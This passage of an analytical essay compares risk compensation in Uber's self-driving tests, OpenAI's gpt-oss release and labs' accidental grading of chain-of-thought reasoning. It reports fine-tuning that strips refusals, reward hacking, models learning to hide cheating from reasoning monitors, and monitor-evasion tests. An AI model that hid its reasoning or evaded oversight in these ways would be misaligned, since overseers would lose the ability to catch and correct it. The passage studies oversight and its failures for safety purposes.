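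An electronic log limits a trucker every working day, so the pressure to speed never goes away, whereas a pause delays a lab only once. A lab can also recover time in ways that a trucker cannot. If it has spare processors, it can run the same automated tests in four weeks instead of six without reducing safety. Tests that depend on people finding unexpected problems are harder to speed up. An outsider would need to know which tests the lab dropped to judge whether a shorter testing period is a weaker safeguard.

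Truckers, like other drivers, decide alone and risk their own lives, whereas several people at a lab must agree to a release, which mostly endangers outsiders. These two differences have opposite effects, and we cannot tell from the trucking study which matters more.

Scott and colleagues recommended more flexible working hours instead of weaker monitoring. In MHL News, they explained that large companies can leave a trailer at a warehouse and drive off with another, while small companies often have to wait for workers to load the truck. The driver can make up those lost hours only on the road. A lab could relieve the same time pressure by agreeing, before a pause begins, to delay the release by as many days as the pause lasts.

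## Uber's self-driving tests and the removal of the second operator

In autumn 2017 the ride-hailing company Uber cut the crew in each of its self-driving test cars from two operators to one, although the software still made frequent mistakes. About five months later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, interviewed staff, obtained company records and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Outsiders therefore know much more about Uber's decision than they usually learn about decisions at AI labs.

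### From two operators to one

At first, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, watched the road and was ready to take over from the computer. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and "tagged" anything unusual, such as a strange manoeuvre by the software. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, this second person also looked out for abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the operations centre.

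In September and October 2017, Uber made the person behind the wheel responsible for both watching the road and tagging events. It had fitted the cars with a tablet on which an operator could tag an event with one or two touches. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

An unnamed source quoted in Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018) said Uber had described the single operator as a step towards having none, and had also admitted it was cutting costs. Some employees objected on safety grounds, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Fortune (2018). A single operator was not standard across the industry, since Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two safety drivers.

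### Braking and checks on attention

Uber's test cars were Volvos with a factory-fitted system that could detect pedestrians and brake for them. This system switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

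Uber's own software offered less protection. When it detected an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second before acting, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, but it didn't warn the operator during that second. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

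The design therefore relied on operators staying attentive, but Uber rarely checked whether they were. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors usually watched the recordings only when someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

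Uber also encouraged operators to report each other's violations, and its video checks depended on these reports. A colleague in the passenger seat was well placed to make them, so removing the second operator probably weakened the video checks too.

### The crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

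At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent and began its one-second wait. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system, assuming ideal sensors and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

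The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures to keep them alert. It concluded that removing the second operator had taken away a layer of protection and given the remaining operator more to do. It did not find that a second operator would have prevented the crash, though one would probably have objected to the first operator watching a television show.

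### What Uber restored

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later with tighter safeguards.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Volvo's emergency braking under computer control | Off | On |
| Uber's own emergency braking | One-second delay, then hard braking only if it could prevent the crash | No delay, and hard braking even if it could only soften the crash |
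| Checks on the operator's attention | Occasional reviews of recorded video | A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber made the two braking systems compatible by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. The conflict was therefore a real technical problem, but the companies could solve it within months. Uber could have delayed testing in 2017 until the systems were compatible.

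### Why Uber cut the crew

Uber's explanation to the NTSB included two of the possible causes. Uber wanted to run more cars, which is about output and cost, and it thought the tablet had made the second operator unnecessary, so it relied on one safeguard in place of another.

Uber misjudged what the second operator did when it substituted a tablet. A tablet can make tagging easier, but it cannot watch the road or notice that the driver is looking at a phone. It also gave the driver a reason to look away. One software engineer told Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018, that the new arrangement was like watching a phone 10 to 15 percent of the time. When Uber brought back the second operator, it explicitly assigned that person to watch the road as well as tag.

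An AI lab could make the same mistake with staff who read records of what its agents have done. If software starts to label the records, managers may conclude they need fewer readers. But the readers may also have been noticing problems nobody had asked them to label.

Uber probably wanted this saving so that it could do more testing. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that the change doubled the distance a pair of drivers could cover. Anonymous insiders also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly and leaders who feared that the new chief executive would cancel the project. Some of the pressure they described came after the cut, when preparations for a demonstration ride intensified in November. But Uber itself gave its larger number of cars as a reason for the cut, and later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress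 had created bad incentives.

There is less evidence that good results made Uber confident. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber dropped the observer partly "since everything was going so well". This was his interpretation, not a finding of the Board.

Uber's own figures suggest that its cars still needed close supervision. Documents described in IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* showed human drivers stepping in during every mile. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that by March 2018, after Uber had removed the second operator, the cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions. The two companies drove on different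 roads and may have counted interventions differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 400-fold gap. Uber's managers may have been encouraged by the improvement, but they had little reason to think that cars needing help every few miles could be supervised less.

Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents under computer control between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car. This record could have further reassured managers, who could easily have concluded that other drivers were the main danger.

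Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that an earlier precaution had made managers feel safe enough to cut the crew, so the case is weak evidence for risk compensation. It also differs from time recovery in trucking, where drivers sped up to regain hours they had lost to electronic logs. Uber instead removed the costly precaution itself, the second operator.

The decision about emergency braking is a clearer example of substitution. According to Business Insider, engineers announced by email in November 2017 that they were turning off the software's ability to brake or swerve sharply. They reasoned that a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers, and that the operator would take over in a real emergency. The concern about other drivers was plausible, since another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 incidents. But the decision made the operator the main protection in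 an emergency only weeks after Uber had given that operator a second job.

The people who made the two decisions may not have known enough about each other's work. One engineer told Business Insider that teams were often unaware that another team had disabled a feature. An AI lab could have the same problem if its training team relaxed limits on an agent because staff were monitoring it, while another team reduced the monitoring because the agent had limits.

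### When a backup encourages risk

The political scientist Scott Sagan had described a similar danger in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 paper about proposals to protect American nuclear facilities by adding guards. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might not improve security. A new guard could be a thief or saboteur. Guards might become less watchful because they expected their colleagues to notice an intruder. And the people in charge might take greater risks because they counted on the extra protection.

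Sagan called the last of these overcompensation, which is a form of risk compensation. If a second operator halves crashes per mile and the company responds by testing its cars over twice as many miles, the expected number of crashes stays the same, so the offset fraction is 1.

Uber's engineers seem to have reasoned this way about braking, since they expected a person to brake hard and so accepted software that would not. Sagan's argument does not explain why Uber removed the second operator, because that decision gave up a backup instead of relying on one too heavily.

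His point about less watchful guards is a reason to be cautious about the remedy, since two operators may each assume that the other is watching. Uber caught 18 operators using phones over a period when, for about half the time, its cars still carried two people, so some of the offenders may have had a colleague beside them. Comparing the rate of phone use before and after Uber removed the second operator would show how much the second person helped, but the NTSB did not publish that comparison.

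Sagan showed that backups can fail in these ways, but he didn't show how often they do. A backup that encourages some extra risk-taking may still be worth having if it prevents more accidents than it causes.

### When a breach becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a different explanation from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle had returned safely each time, so they gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By then, the people who approved the launch believed it was safe, so they were not knowingly gambling with lives.

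*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that some people across NASA's many teams and contractors knew about the danger, but the organisation failed to combine what they knew. The Uber engineer similarly complained that teams did not know what other teams had switched off.

Vaughan's account fits the Tempe operator well. She had completed the test route 73 times under computer control. On her first loop the night of the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, without incident, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB called her behaviour automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails. Because of this tendency, improving a system can make its human supervisor less reliable.

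Uber also stopped following some of its rules without anyone deciding to abolish them. Its policy required drug tests before hiring, but the NTSB found that nobody who started after May 2017 had taken one before the crash. Drugs did not impair the operator in Tempe, so this lapse did not cause the crash, but it shows that a written policy can be a poor guide to what a company does.

The removal of the second operator is harder to explain as drift, because it was a single decision with stated aims and some employees objected to it. Barkett and colleagues, who apply Vaughan's idea to AI labs, contrast her account with one in which managers weigh the benefits of breaking a safety rule against the drawbacks. Uber's decision to run more cars with fewer people in each looks closer to such a calculation, though the managers may well have believed one operator was enough.

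Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell drift from learning. A lab that is learning should change its safety policies when it gets new information about risk, while a lab whose standards are drifting should loosen them in response to competition. By this test, Uber's decision looks more like a response to pressure, because the tablet provided no evidence that the software needed less supervision. The test is imperfect because a company can get evidence that risk is lower and lose ground to a rival at about the same time.

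They concede that labs' changing policies and the departures of safety researchers are consistent with drift but do not prove it. They note that AI developers are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was, but doubt that this awareness is enough. Because they studied only disasters, their sample would never include a company that faced the same pressure and kept its second operator.

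### Organisations that keep their safeguards

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station.

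Repeated success does not always make people careless. The researchers found that many of these organisations treated small errors as warnings and kept several people checking the same operation, even when nothing had gone wrong for years. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called this attitude a preoccupation with failure.

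Sagan had challenged this optimistic view in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The American nuclear weapons programme had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but he found that this record hid a series of close calls. An organisation can therefore look reliable because it has been lucky. The Berkeley researchers also chose their cases for their success, so their work, like a study of disasters, cannot establish how common such organisations are.

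Navies and air traffic control show that drift towards weaker safeguards is avoidable, at least under favourable conditions. They do not lose customers to less careful rivals, and governments pay for their extra staff. Uber had competitors, and its self-driving team had a new chief executive to impress, so it more closely resembles an AI lab.

After the crash, Uber adopted a rule similar to the one on aircraft carriers, allowing any employee of the self-driving unit to report a safety concern and request that testing stop. But managers, who may be under pressure to continue, still decide whether to stop, whereas a sailor on a carrier can stop an aircraft from landing.

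## OpenAI's filtered training data and the release of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download, after filtering hazardous biological material out of their pretraining data. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2. Uber was able to put a second operator back in its cars within nine months of the crash, but a developer cannot take back weights it has published. Most of the available evidence points to reasons for the release other than the filter, although a release with far fewer controls than usual is also what we would expect if the filter had made OpenAI less careful.

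### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI can monitor, restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't do this with gpt-oss. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger on a single high-end processor, so users don't need OpenAI's servers and OpenAI doesn't see what they do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and the company could not add protections or revoke access.

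OpenAI also lost the ability to enforce refusals. It had trained both models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train them to comply. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this to the larger model with a further round of RL. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its other abilities (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

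Businesses that build products on gpt-oss can add their own safeguards, and OpenAI told them they might need to. However, when a user tried to override a business's instructions, the gpt-oss models were worse at obeying those instructions than o4-mini, a comparable model that OpenAI kept on its servers. A business can improve this with more training, but OpenAI cannot make it do so.

### Why filtering can outlast a release

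Filtering is one of the few precautions that can still work after a model is published, because a user cannot re-enable knowledge the model never learned. Attackers can usually undo protections added after pretraining within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of pretraining documents without measurably reducing unrelated abilities.

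The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of text, about 0.05 percent of the amount originally used to train them. An attacker with more text and computing power might restore more of the missing knowledge. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both further training and dangerous information in the prompt. This is a serious weakness for gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to search the web.

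OpenAI's filter may also have been less thorough. The company reused filters built for its earlier model GPT-4o to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. Halving a dataset is much less effective than removing its dangerous documents, since a fact that appeared in 100 documents will still appear in about 50. OpenAI did not publish how many documents the filters removed or how many dangerous ones they missed.

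### Testing the worst case

OpenAI did not rely on the filter alone. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed a skilled attacker with specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy of the model to help with dangerous biology and another to help with hacking, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

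OpenAI researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a stronger model that the company kept on its servers and had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss did worse than o3 even after the extra training, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a network unaided. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

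The margin in biology may have been narrow. According to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 was close to the High threshold and had exceeded the expert standard on three of four biology tests. The fourth test, which measured whether a model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, was therefore especially important. OpenAI added a new test of a similar skill, and o3 fell short of the experts on both. OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss.

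Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker might do better with more data or better tools. An attacker might also continue pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The researchers did not test this, although it would have been the most direct test of how long the filter's protection would last.

### Comparison with models already public

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave this question more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little after publication. They compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

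The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable model in biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. But on most of OpenAI's tests, at least one public model came close. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models any malicious training. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without greatly advancing what open models could do.

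This argument became stronger while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI had first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out with similar biology scores. Part of the case for publishing gpt-oss was therefore based on rivals' releases, which were unrelated to the filter.

Comparisons of this kind can also justify a gradual increase in risk. If ten developers each publish a model 5 percent more dangerous than the last, each can describe its own contribution as small, but the tenth model will be 63 percent more dangerous than the starting model. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider total risk as well as added risk.

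### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method for malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. The changes, which included additional training data and a new test, improved the estimate of the worst case.

METR's review was too narrow to count as an endorsement of the filter. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider groups with more funding than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss extensively and then published its own version. The final guidelines covered ways to improve the tests but not mitigations, which an earlier version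 had included.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between a draft of the paper and the published version, but METR says its conclusions did not change. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how far below them gpt-oss was.

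### Whether the filter made a difference

According to Wallace and colleagues, the worst-case results and the comparison with public models "contributed to" the decision to release gpt-oss. They do not list the filter as a separate reason, but they tested a model trained on filtered data, so the filter could have mattered indirectly. If gpt-oss would have reached the High threshold without the filter, the filter helped make the release possible.

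The evidence that filtering made gpt-oss less capable in biology is weak. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had been trained without halving the biology datasets. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but it did about as well. They concluded that filtering had not produced "easy wins", although they thought the result might also mean that an attacker would gain little by restoring the missing material.

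The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini mainly tests the halving. OpenAI did not say whether o4-mini's training data had also gone through the GPT-4o filters. If it had, the filters would have removed the same dangerous documents from both models' training data, and the models' similar scores would not measure the filters' effect. A better test would compare gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their models. This would have been expensive for the larger gpt-oss model, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, but the smaller one needed just over a tenth as many.

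Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also found it unclear whether the filter had done anything. He expected a good filter to lower scores on virology questions and saw no sign of that. He guessed that the filter had done very little, though he gave a 40 percent chance that its effect was large. Another researcher replied that OpenAI had not disclosed how much effort it put into filtering, how much data it removed or how sophisticated its method was. He thought a company could reveal far more without giving away trade secrets.

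These criticisms make it harder to credit the filter with making gpt-oss safe. They are weaker objections to the release, because the worst-case tests measured what the model could do whether or not the filter had worked. Greenblatt tentatively supported the release, although he thought there was about a 25 percent chance that gpt-oss would count as High in hindsight.

### Reasons for publishing that came before the tests

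OpenAI had wanted for years to publish a capable model. In October 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through a lawsuit.

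The success of DeepSeek's open models increased the pressure on OpenAI in early 2025. Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights, though not all his colleagues agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 1 April, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced that OpenAI would release an open model in the coming months. He cited demand from businesses that wanted to customise models or run them on their own machines (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously given a different reason for not publishing models, that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own.

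OpenAI may have done some of the filtering because it planned to publish gpt-oss's weights. Wallace and colleagues write that they set out to measure the worst case when "preparing to train and release gpt-oss", so the plan to publish probably existed before training finished. Such a plan would also explain why OpenAI halved the biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. However, OpenAI has not said when or why it decided to halve them, and it had built the main filters earlier, for a model whose weights it did not publish.

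There is also no sign that OpenAI tested gpt-oss less because it had filtered the data. It ran adversarial tests on the model and considered outside criticism of how it did so. Publishing the weights unavoidably meant losing safeguards.

### Offsetting or justified relaxation

The offset fraction depends on what OpenAI would have done with an unfiltered model. These invented figures for expected harm show how much.

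| OpenAI's decision | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model on its own servers | 4 | 3 |
| Publish the weights | 10 | 6 |

Suppose OpenAI would have kept an unfiltered model on its servers and published this one only because it trusted the filter. The filter would have reduced harm from 4 to 3 if the model had stayed on the servers, but publishing it raised harm to 6. The offset fraction is therefore 3, and the precaution backfired. If OpenAI would have published the model anyway, the filter reduced harm from 10 to 6 and the offset fraction is 0, even though the filter and the release are the same in both cases.

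The history of the release makes the second possibility more likely. But without the filter, OpenAI might have published only the smaller model, or waited until more open models had caught up. If either is true, the filter caused some offsetting.

A company might also filter its data in order to give more people access. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presents the release as part of the company's mission to put AI in as many people's hands as possible. By the earlier test, this relaxation is justified if total risk still falls. In the first scenario it does not, since expected harm ends at 6 instead of 4. Large enough benefits could still justify that extra harm, but the filter would not. Greenblatt appealed to such benefits, since he expected the release to save lives in the long run even though it might contribute to deaths from bioterrorism.

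By publishing the models, OpenAI also gave up control over every other use of them, including fraud and hacking, which a filter for weapons-related material does little to prevent. In cybersecurity, the case for release rested on the model's limited abilities and hardly at all on its training data.

A few internal records would probably settle whether OpenAI relaxed later safeguards because it had filtered the training data. The most useful would be a release plan dated before the filtering and the papers that the Safety Advisory Group considered. If those papers gave the filter as a reason to accept publication, risk compensation or substitution between safeguards would become much more plausible. Biology scores from an unfiltered version of the model, along with the unpublished thresholds for High capability, would show whether the filter changed the outcome of the safety assessment.

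### Open release in 2026

OpenAI could not make the same argument for its strongest models in 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", a level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore requires stronger safeguards before it can release Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company's safeguards include monitoring and blocking, which it would lose by publishing the weights.

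Altman still defends open models in general. In October 2026 he said that society would have to accept "quite serious" cybersecurity incidents from them in return for freedom, according to 赵's Chinese summary of an interview, *Altman深度访谈*. He also said that a year earlier OpenAI could reasonably have released a slightly unsafe model and expected nothing very bad to happen, but that this was no longer true. In another interview, summarised in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he supported restrictions and testing for the most advanced models but opposed licences for models one or two generations behind, even if some harm resulted.

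OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it would ever publish the weights of a model as strong as Astra. Altman's remarks about licences concern regulation, so they do not commit the company either way. But a rule that exempts older models would eventually exempt Astra, which will be just as good at finding security flaws when it is two generations old. How dangerous it is by then will depend largely on how many of those flaws people have fixed.

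## Leaving the chain of thought ungraded at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI cannot see what people do with gpt-oss, but it can monitor the models on its own servers, for example by using software to check their chain of thought for signs of planned misbehavior. This works only while the written reasoning stays informative, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, try not to reward or punish it during RL. Graders, the programs that score a model's work, may receive its answers and actions but should not receive its reasoning. In 2026 both companies disclosed that some graders had received it.

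### What the restraint costs

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor catch cheating. OpenAI's most advanced model at the time had found two ways to pass programming tests without doing the work, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. An older model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught 60 percent of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95 percent when it also read the chain of thought.

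Baker and colleagues tried penalising a less advanced model whenever the monitor found bad intentions. With a small amount of this training, the model became more capable and cheated no more than before. With much more, it kept cheating, but its reasoning looked innocent and the monitor no longer caught it. Developers cannot easily tell when this change happens, so the researchers suggested putting no strong pressure on the reasoning.

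A developer that follows this advice gives up the early gain. It may also have to accept a model that is slightly weaker or more expensive to run, which Baker and colleagues called a "monitorability tax". They expected companies to be tempted to avoid it. Shorter reasoning, for example, is cheaper but gives a monitor less to read. Companies also want to show users the reasoning, which then has to follow their content rules. A second model can write users a summary that follows those rules, but the researchers saw no equally easy way to avoid the weaker performance or the extra expense.

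What counts as grading the reasoning is not always obvious. If a monitor reveals a faulty training task and engineers repair it, the monitor has influenced training a little. Baker and colleagues had seen no harm from this influence but could not rule it out. Anthropic allows such repairs but does not train models directly against its monitors, and avoids making new training tasks resemble its tests.

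### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with its model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 percent of RL episodes. The error affected only office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and maths problems. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

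Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counted this as the third incident. A separate error had exposed the reasoning to grading in less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The incident with the older Claude Opus 4 seems to have resulted from confusion within Anthropic about whether it wanted to leave the reasoning ungraded.

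In August, Anthropic reported that it had repeatedly thought it had removed almost every source of exposure, then found more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's new estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* and describes them as lower bounds. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a check of 100 random episodes would include at least one with exposed reasoning.

| Model | Episodes trained on with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding one in 100 |
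|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the April figure, possibly because it counts only episodes that Anthropic later used for training.

Redwood Research suggested such a check of 100 episodes. It thought someone could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Going by the table, a 100-episode check would have worked well for Mythos Preview but could easily have missed the exposure in Opus 4.8. Anthropic aims to bring exposure below 0.1 percent with its new controls, according to a news report on Webull. At 0.1 percent, an inspector would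 need to read about 3,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of finding an exposed one. Redwood also proposed an automated test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. It could cover far more episodes than a person could read.

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one of its tests, a model tries to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. For attempts with long reasoning, the success rate had risen from about zero with earlier models to 3.8 percent. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the exposure had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspected that the accidents were not the main cause. He thought Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than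 OpenAI's do, largely because training on their visible output also affects how they reason.

### OpenAI's graders

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found that some graders had seen chains of thought. The newsletter Ninzaverse reported that at least seven models were affected. The system now alerts any researcher who makes this mistake and posts the case where the whole company can see it.

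OpenAI announced the problem in May 2026 and said it had found no clear evidence of harm. Its staff had shown Redwood Research an early draft of their analysis, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined their two main arguments. First, the affected graders gave about the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. Second, the models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability score unaffected, but did not repeat this for the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking.

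Redwood concluded that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The graders might still have responded to the reasoning, but too weakly for OpenAI to detect. The affected grader scored only 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, but a frontier training run is so large that even slight pressure on a small part of it might matter. OpenAI treats the size of its runs as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot estimate the total pressure. Redwood estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the models had become less likely to mention worrying goals in their reasoning. If that happened, OpenAI could have missed evidence of a problem, and later models trained on the affected models' output could have inherited it.

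Whether readers find the analysis convincing also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. Redwood found the analysis very reasonable if OpenAI's undisclosed evidence supports its conclusions, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes the company disclosed only what helped its case. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

Redwood did not think these mistakes had made either company's current models very dangerous. It was more worried that the companies might not be able to carry out a plan reliably. If a lab cannot reliably keep its models' reasoning away from its graders, it may also fail to keep its safety tests out of the training data or to monitor all of its agents, and it would then trust results that it should not.

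### Accident or pressure

The Opus 4 case seems to have resulted from unclear policy, and the later exposures at both companies seem to have been accidents. Neither company changed its rules to allow grading, and both disclosed the errors and added controls. The companies also seem to have gained little from the exposures. A trucker who speeds covers more miles, but OpenAI could not detect a difference in its graders' scores. Recovering lost time is therefore an unlikely explanation for the exposures themselves.

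Pressure may still have influenced what the companies checked. Redwood openly speculated that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks at once and that nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning ungraded in all of them. A couple of person-weeks is very little for a company that trains frontier models, so low priority is a more plausible reason for the missing check than lack of money or time. Redwood similarly argued in Anthropic's defence that the company took more care over the parts of its safety plan it relied on more.

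Anthropic's repeated errors, which did no visible harm, only partly resemble the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. The shuttle engineers knew about the damaged seals and came to accept them, whereas Anthropic's staff thought they had fixed the problem. In April the company also wrote that errors in its training and monitoring showed that its processes would not be rigorous enough for more capable models. The case would look more like drift if Anthropic kept finding exposures of a few percent and stopped treating them as failures.

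A lab could also make reasoning less informative on purpose without grading it. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Marcus is a critic of the company and his account is second-hand. If it is right, OpenAI could keep its promise not to grade reasoning and still lose much of the informative reasoning that the promise was meant to protect. The rescued banks likewise kept to their capital ratios while their loans became riskier.

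### Readable reasoning as grounds for accepting risk

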